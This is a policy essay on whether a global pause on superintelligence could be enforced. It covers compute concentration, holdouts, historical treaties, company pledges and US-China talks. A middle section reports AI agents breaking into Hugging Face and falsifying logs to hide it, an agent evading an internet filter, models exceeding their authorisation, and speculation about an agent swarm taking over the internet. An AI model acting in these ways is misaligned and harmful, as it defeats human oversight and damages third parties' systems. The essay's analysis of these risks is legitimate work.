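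How much policing an AI agreement needs depends on how hard superintelligence is to build, and for how long it stays hard. People who say that a ban on superintelligence would require a world police state assume that building it is, or soon will be, as easy as setting off the homemade nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagines. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. Bostrom thinks that when only a few powerful states can do the damage, a change of attitude in even a handful of them could help a great deal.

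He still doubts that countries can reach an international agreement quickly. Holdouts and domestic opposition can delay it for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

### Who could build it now

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, but the companies closest to it use far more than anyone else could easily obtain. The research institute Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five leading American developers at the end of 2025:

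| Developer | H100 equivalents (millions) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Keeping up with the leading AI developers has become extremely expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A start-up cannot join them without a very rich backer.

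Chinese developers have less compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents. Anthropic alone used slightly more. This excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count by location instead, and find that 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. In the database behind Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, those two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train the most advanced models.

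The number of actors depends on whether companies or governments decide whether to comply. Five American companies and perhaps as many Chinese ones are close enough to the frontier to matter. If ten companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of defying an agreement, the chance that at least one did would be 65 per cent. But governments can stop their companies from defecting. If Washington and Beijing controlled their own companies and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of defecting, the chance that at least one did would be 19 per cent.

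A holdout with enough money could rent some of the compute that the leading AI companies don't use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers used less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The rest was used for other companies' models, video recommendations, biology research and much else. Ownership is more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five owners are subject to American law.

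The supply of new chips depends on even fewer companies. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that American companies design. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* adds that China cannot make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need, so only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese memory. It estimates American output of AI computing power at about 50 times China's.

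Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, gave a US Senate subcommittee figures that imply an even wider gap. He said American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. His figures deserve some caution because he is head of national security at Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls. But nobody in this debate claims that China can yet supply itself with the chips it needs.

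The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which makes much of the memory, could therefore cut most holdouts off from new chips. They could do little about chips already sold, which would keep working for years. Their control of the supply would not protect against the United States, the largest potential holdout, because it has most of the chips in its territory.

### An agreement among a few leaders

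Some people think an agreement should be easy because there are so few builders. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk run four of the five companies in the table, and all four have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe. They are rich, clever and well connected, so if they wanted a joint pause, they could surely hire people to work out the terms and inspections. They would also need the Chinese government to agree, but they have hardly tried to find out what it would accept.

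Five parties can talk to each other directly, and each can promise to stop only if the other four do, so none risks stopping alone. If each were 80 per cent likely to sign and they decided separately, there would be only a 33 per cent chance of all five signing, but in a real negotiation the fourth signature makes the fifth much more likely.

But at least three of the four depend on others to keep their power. Investors, boards or a parent company could replace a chief executive who stopped, and his researchers could leave for a company that hadn't.

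Developers often rent their chips too. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development. If OpenAI had stopped all that work, it would have freed about 870,000 H100 equivalents, more than SpaceXAI's entire supply. OpenAI might have used them to serve its customers, since compute is scarce. Otherwise the owners would have looked for someone else to rent them, and a holdout might have offered the most. A pause among developers would therefore work much better if the big cloud companies, of which there are also only a handful, agreed not to rent out chips for the prohibited work.

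### A holdout that is behind

Holdouts too poor to compete with the leaders can start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the best ones are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put open-weight models three to six months behind the leading models. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

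A lag of half a year is short enough for dangerous abilities to spread quickly. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3 worked out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It did this without human help, by studying security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. It couldn't do the same to Google's Chrome browser. Nobody can recall a model like this once people have downloaded it.

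Still, someone who downloads a model gets only what the leaders had some months ago. To reach superintelligence first, a holdout has to go past the point where the leaders stopped, with no one to copy from there on.

Suppose the leaders pause when they are one year's work short of a dangerous system. The time a holdout needs is its own lag plus that year, divided by its speed compared with theirs:

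| Holdout's position | At the leaders' old speed | At half speed | At a quarter of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 6 months behind | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1 year behind | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

In this example, slowing a holdout down matters more than how far behind it starts. A holdout that starts level with the leaders and moves at a quarter of their speed takes as long as one that starts a year behind and moves at half their speed.

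A holdout that is behind also gives the others time to respond. If it starts a year behind and moves at half the leaders' speed, it needs two years to reach the point where they stopped. If the leaders discover it during those two years, they can restart while still ahead, which makes their threat to restart believable. A holdout that starts level with them takes the lead on its first day of cheating, so they would have to restart from behind.

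Today's followers would probably slow down if the leaders stopped, as ChinaTalk argues, because they learn so much by distilling American models. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. But a pause would only cut off new models, so a holdout could keep distilling the existing ones for as long as their owners sold access to them.

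### Why the margin shrinks

The leaders' margin over a holdout starts to shrink as soon as they stop, because the holdout keeps working. Algorithmic progress also shrinks it, as researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with less compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, several at Epoch AI, estimated from language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

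Suppose a dangerous system would need 500,000 H100 equivalents today, which all five companies in the table have. If the compute needed went on halving every eight months, it would fall to:

- about 177,000 after one year
- 62,500 after two years
- 22,000 after three years
- 2,800 after five years

80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server held the usual eight chips, they had about 2,400 chips. If so, in little more than five years a group like theirs might be able to do a job that only five companies can do today.

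Chips are also becoming more plentiful. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If both trends continued, the share of the world's compute needed for a given system would fall roughly ninefold each year, and a secret project would be much easier to hide among ordinary customers.

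These projections are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed in the example after five years could be anywhere from about 120 chips to 26,000. A pause would also affect the trend, because researchers test better methods on large amounts of compute, and many of them work for the companies that would be pausing. If they stopped that work or kept their results secret, the requirement would fall more slowly. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs and let research on methods continue would gradually become less effective unless it kept lowering the limit and inspectors watched smaller and smaller data centres.

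For this reason, even a well-enforced moratorium probably delays AI development by only a limited number of years. That may be long enough if the safety work needs two or three years, but it is probably too short if the work needs twenty.

### Treaties that some states refused or broke

States have tolerated holdouts and cheats in other agreements. In four well-known cases, the harm a single holdout or cheat could do to everyone else mattered more than how many there were.

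The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The New Indian Express explains that the treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, as they could tests in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, did so until 1980.

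The treaty survived these refusals and did much of what the public wanted from it. Radioactive fallout dropped steeply because the two countries that had produced most of it stopped testing above ground. The harm from fallout depends on how much of it there is, so ending most of these tests prevented most of the harm. A ban on superintelligence could not partly succeed in this way, because the first uncontrolled system might do all the damage. The treaty also did little to slow the arms race, because both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before. AI developers might respond to a partial ban in the same way, by moving their effort into research the ban didn't cover.

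The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is closer to what an AI agreement would need. It allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan tested bombs, and Israel is widely believed to have them. Iraq joined and ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

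Despite this long list of failures, nine countries have the bomb today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have it by the 1970s. The treaty doesn't deserve all the credit, since many countries relied on American protection or never wanted a bomb. But the holdouts were slow because they needed material that is hard to make, much as an AI developer needs advanced chips. North Korea held its first test 21 years after joining the treaty.

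The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weaker in three respects. A tenth nuclear state would be dangerous, but other states could still deter it, whereas nobody can deter an AI system that has escaped human control. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been halving about every eight months, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen at anything like that rate. And the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons, whereas the countries that are ahead in AI would have to give up the most under a moratorium on superintelligence.

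The Biological Weapons Convention is the best example for people who distrust AI treaties. It took effect in 1975 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme existed in 1992.

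The Soviet Union, one of the two strongest parties, broke the agreement for most of two decades, while the United States kept to it. The Soviets gained very little, because biological weapons are hard to aim and might spread back to the country that used them, and the United States could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons. But a party that secretly ran a superintelligence project for half as long might gain power over all the others or kill everyone.

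A large AI project would be harder to hide than a biological weapons program. A bioweapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory and needs no unusual amount of electricity, whereas the leading AI companies use hundreds of thousands of chips that come from a few factories. But if algorithms improved enough to need far fewer chips, AI research would become about as easy to hide as the Soviet work on anthrax. The Biological Weapons Convention also shows the risk of signing an agreement first and arranging inspections later.

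The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with holdouts most successfully. It limited and later phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members agreed to stop trading in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and to stop buying some goods that contained them. A country that refused to join would lose more suppliers and customers with each new member. Members also helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every state in the United Nations has now joined.

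Even so, some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The cheating did little harm to the ozone layer, because damage builds up slowly and the extra emissions were modest.

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits resemble the controls that chip-making countries could place on a holdout. The protocol's limits worked so well partly because industry soon found affordable substitutes, which meant joining cost little. Someone who wants superintelligence for its military power or to cure ageing may not accept any substitute. In that case, losing trade would not change the holdout's mind, so a trade ban would have to leave it unable to build superintelligence. Controls on chips could conceivably do that, whereas no country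 could have stopped a determined outsider from making refrigerants.

### The number of builders and the length of the lead

Whether one holdout is enough to defeat an agreement depends on the holdout. Based on figures for 2025 and 2026, a start-up that refused to join an agreement between the United States and China could not defeat it soon, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips that the two governments and their suppliers could deny it. China acting alone could probably build superintelligence eventually, though it would have far less compute than the American companies and nobody ahead of it to copy. The United States could defeat any agreement by leaving it.

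One of the best measures of how long the number of capable actors will stay small is the least compute anyone has used to match the leaders, and how fast that amount is falling. No developer with a small fraction of the leaders' compute has yet moved ahead of them. DeepSeek, which claimed to have trained a model close to the best American ones for $6 million, seemed in January 2025 to show that almost anyone could compete, but it was following others. If a developer with so little compute did take the lead, the number of capable actors could soon be nearer to a hundred than to ten, and an agreement would need something closer to the policing that Bostrom describes.

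The other is the lead over the next developer when that developer has to work alone. A test of this began in 2026, when the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers made their models harder to distil. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases for lack of chips and that the Chinese lag may grow to nine months. If the lag reaches a year or more, followers depend heavily on the leaders, and a holdout would slow down once the others stopped. If Chinese developers keep pace without American chips and model outputs, a pause that left them out would gain a few months at most.

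## Whether the leading companies and governments want restraint

Few companies and governments could build superintelligence soon, so an agreement depends heavily on what they want. Several of their leaders have publicly asked for AI development to slow down. These requests are weaker evidence of a desire for restraint than they seem, because a tempted gambler also prefers a joint pause to a joint race and so has reason to ask for one. Even an unconditional gambler can safely endorse a proposal that it expects to fail.

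Building AI while rivals build it is weak evidence of whether a company or government wants restraint, because even a player who prefers to cooperate in a stag hunt won't do so if it distrusts its partner. Better evidence is a willingness to do things that put it at a disadvantage, such as losing time while rivals keep working or letting outsiders see its secrets.

### Promises and pauses before September 2026

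In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy in which it had promised to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, an exception much like the one OpenAI made in 2025. A stag hunter might adopt such a rule as protection against rivals that wouldn't wait, but a tempted gambler might adopt it too, because it leaves open what Anthropic would do if its rivals also paused.

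If every company followed this rule, only the leader would have to pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that the top American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader might seldom think its lead was large enough to pause.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to control the speed of the most advanced work. Fist, Khan and colleagues assess the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress. They find evidence that AI is getting close to doing AI research by itself, but are less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They recommend that governments decide now what level of automation would be too risky and, if companies reach it, encourage them to move resources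 from the riskiest research into safety work and wider use of existing models.

The letter shows that some people who build these systems want restraint. They addressed governments, which suggests they didn't expect their employers to slow down alone.

Some of their employers did soon pause some work after a series of accidents. During a test in July, nearly 700 software agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They tried to hide this by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest risk category for hacking.

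On 20 September an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models involving tool use. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI announced the pauses itself, while the news about GPT-6.1 came from the Journal's reporting.

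Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August the company said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Both companies gave up some time, but prudence is only one possible reason. A model that attacks strangers' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and new regulation, and customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions. A company that cared only about profit might well have paused too, and the executives could have been motivated by both prudence and profit. Neither company made its pause depend on what a rival did, so we can also learn little from these episodes about whether either would keep to a joint pause.

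### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Amodei had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his September essay, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack also persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

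His plan has three parts. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need a government waiver, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with China.

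The essay describes four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. The third level includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares this to the missile limits that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1970s, though a speed limit would probably be harder to check.

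Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, the one part that a company can carry out alone. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A stag hunter would want that, but so would a company that is ahead and wants to stay there.

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He said that pacing had been a main subject of recent discussions at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Their support required nothing of them, whereas Altman had at least made a promise about his own company.

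In September, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. He has also asked every developer, including Meta, to use most of its compute for serving customers instead of recursive self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). This would slow the most dangerous research if the others agreed. It would also suit Meta. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch up.

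Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, sounded more alarmed on 22 November. In an essay quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. He criticised industry colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable, and called for "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'". But Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) points out that he named no specific changes. He also did not say whether Meta was on the default path, according to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*.

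Expansión reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a more definite proposal a few hours earlier. He suggested that the companies set common limits on their models, based on how well researchers can understand and supervise them. An unconditional gambler would have little reason to suggest this unless it expected the others to refuse. The proposal still doesn't show whether a company is careful or tempted, because both kinds would prefer common limits to a race.

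### What the companies had done by December

In November Amodei turned his plan into five principles for American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine these models, and the government could block their training or use. The law would require outside evaluators in every frontier company. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. The last principle, pacing, would hold back models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

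Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model on its own, from November to January. Amodei said no accident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the company hadn't made enough progress on safety by then. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety research.

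Lifland has estimated how much waiting periods like these would delay two milestones. His middle estimates are very uncertain and assume that developers apply the wait to every improvement as AI speeds up its own development.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
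| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He thinks the six-week delay in pretraining will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Both may be right. Customers could get Anthropic's next model six weeks late, and some might leave for a competitor, while dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as before. Anthropic would then sacrifice business but very little of its research lead.

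Investors didn't seem troubled. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, after repeatedly warning buyers that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, notes that the shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the essay. A single day's trading proves little, but shareholders evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

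Progress on the pledges was uneven by the start of December:

| Pledge or proposal | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | At work, but without an employee's full access |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | In force as an experiment |
| Delay to Anthropic's next model | Under way until at least January |
| Limits on speed agreed among companies | Still a proposal |
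| A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Still a proposal |

The judgement about the evaluators comes from thezvi, who praises both companies for letting them in. He explains that full access has proved expensive and annoying because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Accepting that burden is good evidence of a company's intentions, so it matters that both companies have so far accepted only part of it.

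Meanwhile, the leading developers kept releasing more powerful models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, weeks before it announced its halt, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's releases are consistent with what Hassabis supported in September, which was a joint slowdown, because nobody had yet agreed to one. His commitment will become clearer if a rival's next model is late and Google has to decide whether to use the time to get ahead.

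Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, has listed actions by Anthropic that he finds hard to reconcile with its principles. The list, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes deals for $500 billion of compute and the February change to the pause policy. Calvin also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He thinks it would have overridden important state laws and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

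Amodei answered by pointing to costly decisions Anthropic had made in favor of restraint. It had delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and filtered biology questions so aggressively that it must have annoyed some customers. Thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks circumstances forced several of them. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas, which addresses part of Calvin's objection.

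Amodei still hasn't said clearly whether he would want a complete pause if everyone joined it, and thezvi wishes he would. Only one of his three reasons for opposing a pause, the fear that authoritarian states would get ahead, would disappear if China paused too. If the other two, AI's benefits and his confidence that developers can make it safe, are enough for him to oppose a pause, Anthropic would join a slowdown but refuse a moratorium, whoever else signed it. But his September essay included a full pause as the highest level of agreement with China, so he may be more open to one than the later essay suggests.

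### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Many critics suspect that Amodei wants rules that would protect Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allows that Amodei's worries may be genuine, but points out that he called for a slowdown when his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and especially to trusting the head of the leading company.

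Critics describe several ways rules could favour the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that only large companies can afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and keep everyone else out. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published by the conservative website Hot Air, argues that outside auditors would come from an AI safety movement to which Anthropic has close personal and financial ties. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Trump made a similar point by asking when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

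Amodei's proposals meet some of these objections. He had already asked for mandatory testing by outsiders in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic's plan at the time covered only developers that had used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and had large revenues or research budgets. A small start-up would therefore have no new paperwork. Amodei also agrees with Karpf that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and under his November principles public agencies could do the testing themselves.

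A waiting period might even hurt the leader most. Suppose one company is three months ahead and must wait 90 days before it uses its new model for research. If the law exempts models that only match the leader's, the follower can use its own as soon as it catches up. Both companies then start using equally good research tools on the same day, and the leader has lost that advantage. A rule that let every developer improve at the same fixed rate would instead preserve the current order. The objection about protecting leaders is therefore much stronger against a fixed rate than against a waiting period like this one.

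A rule can also be useful even if it benefits the companies that support it. DuPont, then the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them, probably partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The limits still protected the ozone layer.

The remaining problem is whether the rules would bind a powerful company that didn't want to obey them. Thezvi doubts that lawmakers can design a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to manipulate, and says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could manipulate it too. If he is right, the rules would mostly burden careful companies, and careless ones would gain on them. Fist and colleagues want policies that avoid penalising cautious developers or creating powers that a few companies could capture. Doing both will be difficult, because companies would have reason to capture an agency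 strong enough to restrain them.

### Washington's desire to win

Trump's public statements are much less favorable to restraint. After Amodei's first essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax", and he told an audience in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins". Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. The New Indian Express notes that such beliefs amount to assuming a very large advantage for the winner, which makes agreement harder in Roussel and colleagues' model.

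Taken literally, however, Bessent's remark suggests a tempted gambler. A government that fears second place that much should prefer a joint pause to an evenly matched race, if it could be sure the pause was real. Trump seems to object for a different reason. In late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to stifle AI. If he expects great benefits from AI and sees little danger in it, he might reject even a pause that China was certain to keep.

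The Trump administration has shown that it will trade some of America's lead in AI for other things it wants. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been willing to sell China Nvidia's fairly advanced H200 chips and has not punished Chinese companies for distilling American models. One reason is that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. China might therefore have something to offer in return for American restraint, though no one has yet shown that Trump would accept such a bargain.

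On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of directors to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The measures it reported include no limit on how fast a company may advance, so a company with no intention of slowing down could have signed. The accord could be useful if the auditor found problems and published them.

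American policy may also change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Amodei published his principles with that in mind, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Trump could veto any resulting bill, so even a Congress that wanted a speed limit might be unable to impose one during his presidency.

### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials talked about AI during trade negotiations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", wording typical of talks that have produced few results to announce. Xi Jinping then visited Washington for three days, and by the end the two governments had agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue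 amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

Both governments have confirmed the dialogue and the channel. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* says that the two leaders also agreed that people should keep control of AI. Other claims about the summit have weaker support. For example, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his term "super intelligence", but Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this and said only that it respected the American wording.

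The incident channel would deal with accidents after they happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be for one to alert the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

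Warnings sent through the AI channel could prevent a frightened government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but a state can want them while racing as fast as it can. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building nuclear weapons. Even an unconditional gambler would gain from the AI channel, because it would lower the risk of the race ending in war and wouldn't slow anyone down.

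Bessent described the next step in a speech on 10 November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi planned to meet in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific countries on 18 and 19 November. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said the countries would keep competing for supremacy in AI. The agenda he described would not limit what either country could build.

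Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. If they learned that the danger was greater than they had assumed, they might want to escape a race that they now prefer.

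### Whether Beijing has refused a slowdown

China's best-known response to Amodei was hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, as accusing Amodei of trying to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper usually follows the party line, but its editorials are not offers or refusals in a negotiation.

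It was also responding to an unequal proposal. Amodei wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and to deny China advanced chips while everyone slowed down. Even a Chinese government that wanted restraint would have rejected those terms. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing's attitude to a deal on equal terms is much less clear, because Washington hasn't offered one.

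Amodei's language may not have helped the case for cooperating with China. In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser complains that Amodei called China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" while asking it to negotiate. The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against common threats. But the study was of ordinary people, and heads of government often negotiate with states they have insulted.

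China's conduct at home also gives some grounds for doubt. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why the Chinese government has not tried to slow AI research, when it readily uses its power to suppress possible harms and routinely censors video games to protect public morals. China's leaders may think the danger is small, which would make them likely to gamble. Or they may think that if China slowed down alone, it would fall further behind and do little to make anyone safer. A cautious government in second place could reach that conclusion, and Trump's promise not to slow down gives China more reason to do so.

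The evidence therefore doesn't show whether China is a gambler or, if it is, what kind. The answer depends largely on how much its leaders fear losing control of AI, and their public statements reveal little about that.

### What the public wants

Americans favour caution on AI by large margins, at least when pollsters ask about it in general terms. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed 3,128 adults. Asked to choose, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

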